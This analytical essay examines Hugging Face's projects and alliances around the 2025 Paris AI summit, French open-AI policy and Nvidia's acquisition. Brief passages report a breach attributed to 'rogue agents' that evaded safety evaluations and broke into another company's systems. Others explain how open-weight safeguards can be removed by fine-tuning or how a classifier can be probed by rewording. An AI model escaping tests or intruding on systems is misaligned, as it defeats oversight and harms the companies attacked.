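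Hugging Face's projects entered the programme through the "Convergence AI" competition. France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan, launched it in November 2024 to find AI projects with results to show at the summit. More than 100 applications arrived in four business days, and an interministerial jury chose 35, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2025). The short application period favoured organisations with a project already under way, and Hugging Face had been working on its energy rating for most of a year.

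Officials announced the winners on 12 December. The list released through the French Foreign Ministry covers health, jobs, climate and agriculture, culture and democracy, inclusion, and the "fundamentals of AI". Thirteen of the 35 projects are in the last category, including both of Hugging Face's and a few on safety, such as Apollo Research's tests for deceptive models. Hugging Face was the only organisation to lead two projects, although it shared the AI Energy Score with its partners.

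In February the government listed the AI Energy Score among the competition's ten major results, under the heading "AI à la française: Safer, More Responsible, More Open, More Inclusive". The Frugal AI Challenge was not on the list. Selection gave Hugging Face official standing and a public platform, but it is not evidence that the company had any say over the agenda. The two projects were a small share of the 35, and the jury chose projects for the summit but did not set its five themes.

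### The Frugal AI Challenge

Hugging Face ran the contest with the environment ministry and Data for Good, a French association that puts data scientists to work on social and environmental causes. It was announced in December 2024 and took place over four weeks in January. Entrants could attempt any of three tasks, each sponsored by an organisation that wanted to use the result. Hugging Face's *Announcing the winners of the Frugal AI Challenge* explains why each sponsor needed a small model:

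| Task | Sponsor | Why the model had to be small | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect climate disinformation in text | QuotaClimat | It has thousands of hours of television and radio transcripts to check | "A lightweight SentenceBERT + MLP approach to lower emissions" |
| Spot early signs of wildfire in camera images | Pyronear | It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, in forests without internet access | "Consulting for Good" |
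| Hear illegal logging in forest recordings | Rainforest Connection | It must work without internet access | "The Quefrency Guardian" |

The organisers received 64 final submissions. They judged each on its accuracy on a hidden test set and on the energy it used in training and inference, measured with CodeCarbon. The contest was therefore broader than the AI Energy Score, which leaves out accuracy and training. However, Hugging Face announced the winners without giving their accuracy or energy figures or explaining how the judges weighed the two, so the announcement does not show how much accuracy a winning team gave up to save energy.

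Hugging Face presented the contest as an attempt to change the industry's belief that bigger models perform better, which Luccioni and her co-authors had already attacked. The three tasks suited that purpose well. A model that must run on a Raspberry Pi in a forest has to be small, regardless of whether bigger models generally perform better.

QuotaClimat's task also shows that efficiency does not always lead to frugality, sometimes for good reasons. Hugging Face estimated that the job could take hundreds of hours and cost thousands of dollars with a commercial model. A cheap model would make it possible to monitor far more broadcasts, so total energy use might well rise. Few people concerned about the climate would object to this rebound effect. Deciding whether it is worthwhile requires considering the service's purpose, which is part of the French definition but is not something CodeCarbon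 measures.

### Luccioni's keynote and television interview

The winners appeared on 11 February at the Forum for Sustainable AI, a one-day event at the environment ministry. More than 300 people attended, and frugal AI was the central theme, according to Greentech Innovation's *What to remember from the Forum for Sustainable AI*, but the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, put attendance at 200. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a think tank that opposes the industry's current direction, gave the opening keynote, and the sustainability heads of Nvidia and Google joined the panel that followed.

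Luccioni spoke late in the afternoon. In the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's final programme, *Forum pour l'IA durable*, she had fifteen minutes for a keynote on AI's "compass", after which she introduced the contest winners. According to the programme's summary of the keynote, developers usually judge models by performance alone, but energy efficiency could become a key measure too. The keynote was to cover the tools for measuring efficiency, the ways to improve it and the energy they save. The summary doesn't mention rebound effects or the question of whether a task needs AI at all, although an earlier panel had asked whether people were using AI to fight forest fires or to make pictures of cats.

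She had discussed a wider range of issues three days earlier in a television interview, France 24's *Paris AI Summit* (2025). When the presenter asked her to name the biggest ethical concerns as AI advances, Luccioni mentioned her paper with Varoquaux and Whittaker and said the concerns were all linked. She said developers train bigger and bigger models on people's data, which she connected with "surveillance capitalism", and the environmental impact grows with the models. A huge model is also hard to study, she said, so it can discriminate in ways nobody understands. She asked who owns the models and whose data they contain, and pointed out that fewer people can afford an expensive model, while universities and people in poorer countries can own small ones.

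She did not mention catastrophic misuse, loss of control or extinction. The omission fits the priorities she had set out in 2023, but little can be concluded from it, because the presenter had introduced her as an expert on ethics and sustainability, had spent the first part of the interview on the environment, and asked about ethics, not safety. The answer does show which concerns came to her mind first when she had a large audience in the week of the summit.

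Luccioni also disagreed with her hosts about data centres. The presenter raised a deal between France and the United Arab Emirates to build a very large one. France would also announce €109 billion of AI investment at the summit. Luccioni granted that French electricity is low in carbon, but France 24 quoted her as saying that the push for "sovereign compute", meaning data centres that a country owns on its own soil, "often goes against sustainability principles". She would rather see smaller data centres in disused city warehouses, with the waste heat piped into homes, though she admitted that this lacked the "pizzazz" of a multibillion-dollar deal. She still praised the summit for bringing together chief executives, governments, researchers and campaigners who rarely meet. She also wanted legislation to force companies to be more open about their models.

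### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

On the day of the forum, France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's press release, *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The release also quotes the minister as saying "more than 80 members", and UNEP (2025) gave a figure of over 100, probably because organisations were still signing up.

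Hugging Face was a founding member of the coalition, alongside Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. The United Kingdom supported the coalition, although it refused to sign the summit's declaration. Sustainable Tech Partner's *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were also absent, so most of the companies with the largest models and data centres had stayed out.

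The ministry said the coalition would strengthen sustainable AI's place in the global discussion "in much the same way AI security or AI ethics are studied". Its stated aim was to add sustainability to the agenda alongside safety, though sustainability may still have taken time and attention from safety.

Members of the Coalition for Sustainable AI promised very little. They endorse the "shared vision" in its founding document, committing themselves in general terms to using AI for the UN's development goals and encouraging environmental uses of AI. They also support common methods for measuring AI's impact, studies of that impact from mining to disposal, ways for companies to report it, and research into leaner algorithms. There are no targets or deadlines, no company has to publish anything, and members don't have to endorse one another's projects. The vision is also less demanding than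 the French idea of frugality. It includes a warning that AI's footprint could "pose a limit to the deployment of AI at scale", but no suggestion that some uses of AI might be unnecessary.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, refused to join the coalition. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that it would "merely feign resolve in the face of the climate crisis" and called this kind of activity window-dressing. They thought the summit had wasted a chance to challenge the "bigger-is-better" mentality of the large technology companies. Luccioni, whose employer had joined the coalition, shared their criticism of that mentality.

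The coalition doesn't seem to have answered AlgorithmWatch directly, but its organisers had anticipated the complaint in a Q&A in the founding document. They accepted that the coalition was not legally binding but said it signalled "a strong will" to take part, and that it was meant to connect existing organisations rather than add another. AlgorithmWatch was right that the coalition binds nobody, so it is fairer to judge it by what its members have done since.

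The Coalition for Sustainable AI (2026) reported that it had grown to about 220 members, with the support of 23 countries and international organisations. In 2025 it set up a members' directory and an online list of projects, started a group on AI and the oceans, and sent representatives to events including the UN climate conference in Brazil. For 2026 it planned a guide to help public bodies buy sustainable AI. It has also worked with international standards organisations on a common approach to measuring AI's environmental impact. They first published the approach in Paris, and ITU (2026) updated it for the next summit, in India. The coalition's account gives no figure for energy saved.

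The coalition's most significant political result came in December 2025, when the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. Kenya, one of the coalition's founding supporters, had proposed it. It is unclear how much the coalition contributed, and the assembly's resolutions don't bind governments.

The main practical project of 2026 was another contest, the Resilient AI Challenge. France, India and UNESCO launched it with the coalition at the Indian summit in February, and Hugging Face supported it. Teams compressed one of three existing models, made by Mistral AI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam, to reduce its energy use. The rules were clearer than in Paris. According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Resilient AI Challenge*, compressed models had to reach a set level of accuracy, and the qualifying model that used the least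 energy won. The organisers ran every entry on identical hardware. They awarded the prizes in Geneva on 8 July to teams from an Indian military engineering college, two Chinese research institutions and the French consultancy Wavestone.

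## Public-interest AI and open safety tools: Current AI and ROOST

Hugging Face led its two energy projects, and in Paris it also backed two organisations that others had set up: Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, and ROOST, a non-profit that provides free online safety tools. Martin Tisné, France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, founded Current AI and headed AI Collaborative, a philanthropic group that supported both organisations.

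### Public-interest AI need not be open source

A project counts as public-interest AI if its makers intend it as a shared good, and whether it is also open source depends on what they let other people do with it.

In *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) reported Tisné's view that data, not computing power, was holding back public goods in AI. Tisné said governments often have the data but would have to release it in "a secure and privacy-preserving way". He had in mind something like a health ministry letting cancer researchers train models on patient records inside a secure system that it controls. That would be public-interest AI, but it would not be open source because nobody could copy or share the records.

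It also works the other way round. Hugging Face's Transformers library is open source, but the company develops it to support its own business.

### What Current AI promised

Current AI launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in promised funding and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The launch release, MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), sorts its backers into four groups:

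| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Core partners | French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations |
| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI |
| Champions | Eleven individuals, including Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI |

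Current AI would use the money to widen access to datasets in fields such as healthcare, education and the media, and to pay for open standards and tools. It would also support "accountability", meaning audits of AI systems, more transparency and more public involvement.

Tisné also wanted to fund small models for particular tasks, close to what Luccioni had been arguing for. Kahn explained that small models use less energy and are easier to deploy safely, in the AI ethics sense that developers could more easily stop them from amplifying bias or discriminating. The release lists trust and safety and AI auditing among Current AI's areas of interest. An audit could in principle test for dangerous abilities, but the release doesn't mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

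### Whether Hugging Face paid

Hugging Face was a supporter, not a core partner. Delangue and ten other industry figures, the "champions" in the table, also signed an open letter supporting the partnership. The day before the launch, Kahn reported ten signatories, but the release lists eleven.

There is no good evidence that the company gave money. The release names several funders, but not Hugging Face. Kahn took the label "supporters" to suggest that these organisations had committed less than the core partners, but he gave no sum.

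The list of champions suggests that "supporter" may have meant little more than an endorsement, since all five supporters had a leader who signed the letter. A signature alone can't have made a company a supporter, because Mensch signed and Mistral AI isn't listed. Perhaps a company also had to agree to the use of its name. Hugging Face may have given a small amount of money or free help without anybody announcing it, but the public record supports only the endorsement.

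### What Current AI has done with the money

Current AI spent very little of its money in the first year. It announced an interim committee in May, three months after the launch (Current AI, 2025), and later hired Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, as chief executive. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the organisation had only just started spending. France had put in €100 million, about a quarter of the original total. Commitments had passed $400 million, so they seem to have grown little in the seventeen months since the Paris summit.

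The clearest result so far is Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI and its partners built in seven weeks. It is the first step in AI Potluck, a year-long project to assemble a complete AI product from open components. The chatbot runs on Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The Swiss team published the training data and methods along with the model, so Alpha Chat is both public-interest AI and open-source AI, even on a strict definition of open source.

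Alpha Chat's designers avoided several features of commercial chatbots. It doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking for as long as possible. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and lets them delete all their data with one click. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* advertised a second version, Alpha v0.2, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

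These features are sensible but have little to do with frontier safety. Still, one cheap chatbot is poor evidence that Current AI took resources away from frontier safety. In February 2025, the fund mattered because its announcement gave the summit's public-interest theme a large funding figure and a list of famous backers.

### How ROOST began

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) grew out of a problem that the chat platform Discord had faced itself. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' services for spam, abuse and harassment, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord was one of those customers and had to build its own system from scratch, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025). Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, said that safety engineers across the industry complained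 of rebuilding the same basic tools at every company they joined.

The new non-profit would build such tools once and give them away. Platformer put its initial funding at $27 million, while Camille François gave a figure of $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. François had helped develop the project at Columbia University and co-written the report on the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety.

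Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox were ROOST's founding partners from industry. Its philanthropic founding partners were AI Collaborative, the Knight and McGovern foundations, Project Liberty Institute and the organisations of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Hugging Face was in a larger second group of "launch partners", with Mozilla, Microsoft, Bluesky, Wikimedia and others. François thanked Delangue, Wolf, Jernite and their colleague Irene Solaiman for their involvement since the 2023 British summit, so the company's connection with ROOST predated the Paris agenda. She also thanked President Macron and his team for making ROOST "a key outcome" of the Paris summit.

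ROOST started with three kinds of tool. The first would help platforms find, remove and report child sexual abuse material. The second was classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "harassment" and "not harassment". Roblox had already contributed a classifier for voice recordings. The third was a console where human moderators could review posts, with features to make the work less distressing. ROOST left content rules to each platform. Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined.

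### Jernite's case for sharing safety tools

In *ROOST*, the post announcing Hugging Face's partnership, Jernite argued that companies should treat safety tools as a shared good and stop guarding them as a competitive advantage. He began by pointing out that safety measures depend on the tools people have, yet discussions of AI safety often overlook what those tools can do, what they cost and what they need to work.

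Open safety tools only help companies that want to use them, and a shortage of tools does not explain platforms' recent cuts to safety work. Platformer reported that platforms had laid off many of their safety staff since 2023. Meta had recently stopped using automated systems it already had for detecting harassment and misinformation.

Jernite also thought that secrecy makes tools worse, since the people affected by them can't see how they work. Computer security offers some support for this view. Platformer pointed out that when the code of security software was published, people found and fixed flaws faster, and more companies could afford the software. Publishing it had seemed odd in the 1990s because attackers could read the code too.

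The comparison with encryption is imperfect. Good encryption stays secure even when an attacker has read all the code, because the attacker still lacks the key. A classifier has no key, so someone with a copy can privately reword a threat until the program lets it through. Platforms can limit the problem by keeping their own rules and thresholds private, which ROOST's approach allows, but a published classifier is still easier to practise against than a hidden one.

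Companies had also been less secretive than Jernite implied. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child abuse, and a Meta tool for finding copies of banned posts were already available to others. However, people could have access to these tools without knowing how well they worked. In November 2026 ROOST announced independent research to map the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material and to produce a guide to evaluating them. The need for this study supports Jernite, because it suggests that the people who buy and run these tools lacked good figures on their accuracy.

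His point about small developers is the best supported. He wrote that they often can't afford to build safety tools, that commercial ones may not fit their needs, and that some vendors refuse them access. Bluesky's team estimated that matching the protections of an established social network takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". Bluesky now runs Osprey, a free ROOST tool for investigating abuse. By the summer of 2026, Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day at Bluesky and other organisations. Jernite's hope that ROOST might "entirely eliminate" the barriers was too optimistic, because a small team still has to find somebody to install the software, write the rules and review what it flags.

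Safety decisions involve trade-offs between different people's interests, and Jernite wrote that large developers left to make them alone have neglected marginalised people "time and again". He gave no examples in the post, though there are many cases of biased AI systems, including in his own research. Open tools would not necessarily correct them. Publishing a classifier lets outsiders find out whether it treats one dialect as more abusive than another, but only if someone has the time to check, and the company must also care about the result.

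Finally, Jernite wanted tools for every stage of development, from collecting data to running an app, because developers who add protection only at the end build weaker systems. Common Crawl, another ROOST partner, supplies web data to many AI developers. If it removes abuse images from its collection, no model trained on that collection can learn from them, and developers who use the data don't have to remember to turn on a filter.

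These premises make a good case for opening safety tools but a much weaker one for opening the models themselves. Jernite did not separate the two cases when he added general praise for open AI development. But OpenAI and Google could be founding partners of ROOST while keeping their best models closed, and ROOST's work did not require them to change that. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, saw ROOST as joining openness to safety, which is a fair description of the tools.

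### When users can take the safeguards off

The obvious objection is that people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and a user who runs the model on a private computer can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse some requests, which a fairly small amount of further training can undo. Filtering the training data is harder to reverse, but a determined user can try to train the model on the missing material.

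Most of ROOST's tools are of the separate kind. They help operators who want to protect their services, but they don't stop someone who downloads a capable model to misuse it. Jernite didn't discuss that kind of misuse.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies, in July 2026 to improve cybersecurity, and Hugging Face joined. Its founding text, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, acknowledges that people can misuse open models and strip out their guardrails. It argues that closed systems carry similar risks, that keeping weights secret doesn't stop determined attackers from getting powerful AI, and that restrictions on open models would take them away from defenders. The alliance therefore wants openness combined with strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, thorough testing and quick repairs.

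Its main evidence was a break-in at Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, attributed the breach to OpenAI's "rogue agents", which the non-profit Redwood Research later investigated. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, closed AI tools blocked parts of the analysis because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. With the model's help, staff reviewed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

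This is a strong example of how a defender can benefit from a model that no supplier can switch off. The origin of the attack also supports the claim that closed models are dangerous too, but the risks of open and closed models aren't necessarily equal. GLM 5.2 was useful because nobody else could refuse Hugging Face's requests, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. Closed developers could also solve the defenders' problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version.

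"Quick repairs" is the least convincing part of the reply, because the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one, while the developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once or block an account. The alliance's answer works best for models whose worst misuse is something defenders can withstand. If a model could help a small group start an epidemic, giving defenders more access would offer little reassurance.

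### What kind of safety ROOST serves

ROOST's work since Paris shows what its founders meant by safety. These are some of the main projects listed on its blog, with the harm that each addresses:

| When | Project | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ROOST announces Coop and Osprey, free tools for content safety and for investigating threats | Child abuse, fraud and other abuse on platforms |
| Second half of 2025 | ROOST and OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, a core part of OpenAI's own safety system | Harmful content |
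| December 2025 | Open Safeguard Hackathon | Online harms in general |
| 2026 | A guardrail from Mila, a Montreal research institute, that detects signs of suicide risk | Self-harm, especially among young people using chatbots |
| 2026 | Roblox, Mistral AI and others add models to ROOST's collection | Harmful text and images, dangerous conversations, exposure of personal data |
| November 2026 | Research on tools that detect child sexual abuse material | Child abuse |

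Almost all of this work is on trust and safety. Some of it extends the field to harms from AI products, such as a chatbot responding badly to a suicidal teenager. No post title on ROOST's blog up to November 2026 mentions biological weapons, tests of dangerous abilities or loss of control.

The hackathon is a good example because OpenAI, a leading developer of closed models, and Hugging Face, the main platform for open ones, hosted it together with ROOST. They met in San Francisco on 8 December 2025 to work on a shared safety problem, which was how open models could help create "safer digital spaces", according to OpenAI's *Open Safeguard Hackathon Interest Form*. ROOST's partnership with Mila began with the safety of young people, although the institute, which Yoshua Bengio founded, might also have brought ROOST closer to frontier safety.

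Some of the tools could nevertheless do both jobs. PolicyLM, a small model from the company Musubi that joined ROOST's collection in 2026, takes a policy written by the user and scores content from 0 to 1 in each of the policy's categories. A platform could give it a policy on harassment, and an AI developer could give it one on requests for help with making a pathogen. ROOST's software would then be a useful component of frontier safety, but the developer would still have to do the hardest parts of the job, which are getting biologists to write the policy and testing whether the classifier catches disguised requests as well as obvious ones.

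Hugging Face moved closer to frontier safety through the Open Secure AI Alliance. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, reported the launch on 27 July 2026, and The News International's *Nvidia forms industry-wide AI security alliance after Hugging Face hack* (2026) linked it to the danger of autonomous agents that evade safety evaluations. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems is a failure of control, even if nobody dies. The alliance's members are working on ways to verify an agent's identity, isolate it and trace its actions, which could help prevent another such escape.

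Evertiq's *Nvidia leder ny global säkerhetsallians för AI, men OpenAI, Google* (2026) reported more than 30 member companies at launch. Nvidia's own list has about 120 names, but ROOST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. Cawley (2026) noted the three companies' absence in the headline of *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. So the companies with the strongest models are not in the group that Hugging Face joined after the break-in, although Google and OpenAI had helped to found ROOST.

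The contribution credited to Hugging Face is Safetensors, a file format for model weights that it has offered to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software. Files in some older formats could hide a program that ran as soon as somebody opened them. Safetensors prevents this, which is especially important on a site where strangers share millions of models. It protects people who download a model from whoever uploaded it, but it doesn't protect anyone else from what they then do with the model.

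The alliance is also a lobbying effort. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it shares Hugging Face's commercial interest in keeping them free of restrictions. In its founding text, the alliance asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes "blanket restrictions" on open frontier systems. A rule that barred developers from releasing a model only if it failed a test for catastrophic abilities would not be a blanket restriction. The alliance calls for rigorous evaluation but does not say whether its members would keep a model's weights private if the evaluation went badly.

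## Open innovation in French policy and where Hugging Face differed

The French government promoted open AI in Paris because it wanted open models and shared resources, such as public supercomputers, to help build a national and European AI industry, a policy known as open innovation. Hugging Face supported much of this policy, but often wanted openness for different reasons. Luccioni in particular disagreed with the government on data centres and regulation.

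### Three reasons to want open AI

On 11 February 2025 Clara Chappaz, France's digital minister, told a crowd at the start-up campus Station F that AI could not stay "in the hands of only a handful of countries" (Walt, 2025, *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*). Delangue had given TIME a similar warning about power "in the hands of a few", but he was worried about too few developers, not too few countries. If a dozen new American companies caught up with OpenAI, that would ease his concern considerably without addressing hers.

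People usually favour open AI for at least one of three reasons. Scientists want scrutiny, because outsiders can't properly check a model they can't examine. Published weights help, but tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data. Smaller companies want to compete with the dominant firms, and mainly need weights they can legally use in a product. Governments want sovereignty, meaning AI that no foreign company or state can switch off. Open weights can provide this because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but for France, a closed model from a French company could provide it too.

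Hugging Face used all three arguments in its March 2025 submission to the White House's science office. On scrutiny, it wrote that developers' private tests of their own models "have limited scrutiny", while open evaluations let more people check the results. On competition, it warned that publishers were selling data to the big developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, which threatened to "lock out small open developers". It made the national argument just as plainly, but for America, writing that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science" and that AI development should stay "aligned with American values".

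Hugging Face's economic evidence was weaker. It cited an estimated 2,000-fold return on open systems, so that $4 billion of investment might produce $8 trillion of value. The next $4 billion is unlikely to do the same, because the extremely valuable open software is already used by nearly every company, and most new projects never come close to that.

Wolf had made a broader case in 2024, telling the news agency AFP that decentralised AI was better "for society and for humanity in general" (TechCentral.ie, *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI’s warehouse*).

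French ministers argued for openness mostly on grounds of sovereignty and competition, which are hard to separate in France because the dominant firms are American. Anne Le Hénanff, a later minister for AI, told a 2026 inquiry at the Assemblée nationale that digital sovereignty was "le fil rouge", the guiding thread, of her work. Ministers made less of the argument that openness allows scrutiny, though Barrot had signed Mozilla's statement in favour of it. The government also launched INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, in January 2025. INESIA does not depend on open models, because a state institute can test models that are never released to the public.

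### From the 2018 strategy to BLOOM

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. Business France's *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), the state investment agency's brochure for the summit, divides it into three phases:

| Phase | Public money | Purpose | What it paid for or set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2018 to 2022 | €1.5 billion | Research | Four research institutes, the Jean Zay supercomputer, a national hub for health data |
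| 2, from 2022 | €1 billion | Innovation | Nine training and research centres, a bigger Jean Zay |
| 3 | No total given | Wider use of AI | INESIA, help for businesses and public services, public debates |

Openness was a selling point in this strategy. In its chapter on talent, Business France praised the country's "unique open-source ecosystem" and gave Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Probabl and scikit-learn as examples. Probabl develops scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that Varoquaux helped create.

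The state's largest contribution to an open model was the computing time it gave BLOOM. BigScience, the research project that Hugging Face coordinated, trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay in 2022. According to a critical blog post, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026), training took three and a half months and a million GPU hours. That is equivalent to about 390 GPUs running day and night.

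BLOOM served all three purposes to some extent. Researchers could study a large model and how its makers had built it, people outside the big companies could use it, and the computer used to train it belonged to the French public. But the computer's chips came from Nvidia, and developers soon moved on to stronger open models such as Meta's Llama. Public computing time had produced a useful scientific resource, but not a lasting French alternative to the American models.

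In March 2024, the government's AI commission published *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, which made 25 recommendations and called for about €5 billion a year over five years, twice as much each year as the first two phases had cost altogether. The commission warned of economic decline if France missed the AI revolution. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, later Macron's summit envoy, and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its members included Martin Tisné, Varoquaux and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, but no one from Hugging Face. Varoquaux published his critique of scale with Luccioni six months after the report.

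### Macron's €109 billion

President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment on 10 February 2025, in his speech at the end of the summit's first day. He described it as private investment, French and foreign, without mentioning a public share (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The total was made up of promises from companies and investors, which the state had worked to attract. Walt instead described France as putting in the money, "much of it from private sources".

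Macron said the sum was on the same scale as recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two countries. He was presumably referring to Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. The French figure was slightly higher per person.

Much of the money was for data centres. Macron offered investors 35 sites, and Business France put the capacity of the largest at up to one gigawatt. His main selling point was nuclear electricity. He told the audience that it was "plug, baby, plug" in France, in contrast to the "drill, baby, drill" of a "good friend" across the ocean, plainly meaning Donald Trump.

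France had electricity to spare. Macron said it had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses nearly 9, so the whole surplus would supply about ten. The government was also making electricity cheaper for big users. Business France advertised a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centres and a further €5.70 off network fees, both with conditions. A one-gigawatt site that ran constantly and qualified for both would save about €140 million a year.

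The rest of the speech was about speed and industry. Macron wanted to train 100,000 people a year in AI, up from 40,000, and to approve data centres as urgently as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He asked European companies to "buy European", pointing out that American, Chinese and Indian buyers already preferred good products made at home. He also promised to simplify French and European rules.

When Macron spoke of working "in an open world", he meant cooperating with American, Chinese and Indian companies. He did not mention open-source models, which suggests that he thought power stations and quick permits would do more to attract investors to France. The omission doesn't show that he opposed open models, because he was addressing investors and had left regulation and the public interest for the next day's meeting of leaders.

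### Agreement on small companies, disagreement on big data centres

Hugging Face and the French government both wanted companies to have a choice of suppliers, and both wanted the state to help smaller developers get computing power and data. Hugging Face asked the US government to reserve part of its publicly funded computing for open-source projects, much as France had done for BLOOM. Business France promised support for French cloud companies and easier access to public supercomputers, which it called an alternative to the "American cloud giants". Both Hugging Face and the French government had also backed Current AI, although only France is known to have given it money.

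Hugging Face and the French government were further apart on data centres. Luccioni had told France 24 that the push for sovereign ones often conflicted with sustainability. The company was milder in its submission, where it asked the American government to promote "the most efficient tool that meets performance requirements". It claimed that models with 2 billion parameters could do what had taken more than 100 billion two years earlier. If most jobs need only small models, a country has much less reason to build gigawatt data centres.

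Macron answered that France could run large data centres cleanly. French electricity produced 21.3 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to Business France, about a fourteenth of the 2023 EU average. In his foreword to the brochure, Macron argued that hosting the world's AI infrastructure in France would therefore reduce the industry's footprint.

That is true only if a data centre in France replaces one that would have used dirtier power elsewhere. If it is an extra data centre, emissions go up. France also already sells its surplus electricity to its neighbours. If data centres use it instead, those countries will have to replace it, and some of the replacement will probably come from gas.

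Whether France needs huge data centres depends largely on whether sovereignty means running useful AI or keeping up with the most capable AI. Small models may be all a French hospital needs, but France can't rival the best American systems with them. Macron wanted France back "in the race", which suggests he meant keeping up. His government was not entirely behind this approach, as the environment ministry spent the following day promoting frugal AI.

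The clearest disagreement on regulation was between Macron and Luccioni, who wanted laws requiring companies to disclose more about their models. France had already resisted strict rules for general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations on the EU's AI Act, when Mistral was lobbying against them. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank IFRI told RFI that Mistral had "a lot of support from the French government".

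Hugging Face as a company was closer to Macron. Its submission to the White House asked for "strong documentation and transparency standards", public tests and simpler compliance for people sharing data, but not for a disclosure law. The company may have judged that the Trump administration would reject one, so the submission doesn't prove that it disagreed with Luccioni.

Simpler rules and more transparency can also go together. A government could approve data centres in weeks and still require their operators to publish how much electricity they use. Most of the simplification Macron described concerned permits and delays, with clinical trials as one example. The two aims conflict when a company considers disclosure requirements to be red tape.

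### How French was Hugging Face?

Business France listed Hugging Face, with a valuation of €4.3 billion, under a heading about "French companies" competing with the world's biggest. The text below the heading is more carefully worded, describing France as the "R&D base or decision-making center for Europe" of Hugging Face and others, which would also fit an American company with a large Paris office.

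There were good reasons to claim Hugging Face as French. All three founders are French, and in 2026 Delangue said "a big part of the team" was too. The company had also joined Station F in its early years. The New York company was already about a year old when Station F opened in 2017, so Walt was wrong to write that Wolf incubated the start-up there before setting up the headquarters in New York.

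Hugging Face was American in ownership and legal status. French investors took part in several funding rounds, but TechCentral.ie reported that the largest sums came from American investors, including the New York firm Lux Capital and the basketball player Kevin Durant. In March 2025, a month after French officials had presented it as French, the company described itself to the White House as a "community-driven U.S. company".

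A national champion is usually a company that a government supports because it expects the company to serve the national interest. Mistral fitted that description. Hugging Face had accepted French help and brought France real benefits, but it had never promised to put French interests first. Wolf had been fairly frank about this at the summit. At Station F, on the same day that Chappaz told founders France was relying on them to build their companies "here", Wolf advised them to think "I am building a global company" rather than "I am building a French startup".

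### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* divides the price into about $11.9 billion for the company and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares to keep its staff. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that the total is about 86 times annual revenue, so Nvidia was paying for Hugging Face's position in open AI, not its current sales.

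Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted serious concern in the EU over the deal's size and what it meant for European sovereignty. The Next Web noted that Nvidia abandoned its attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected.

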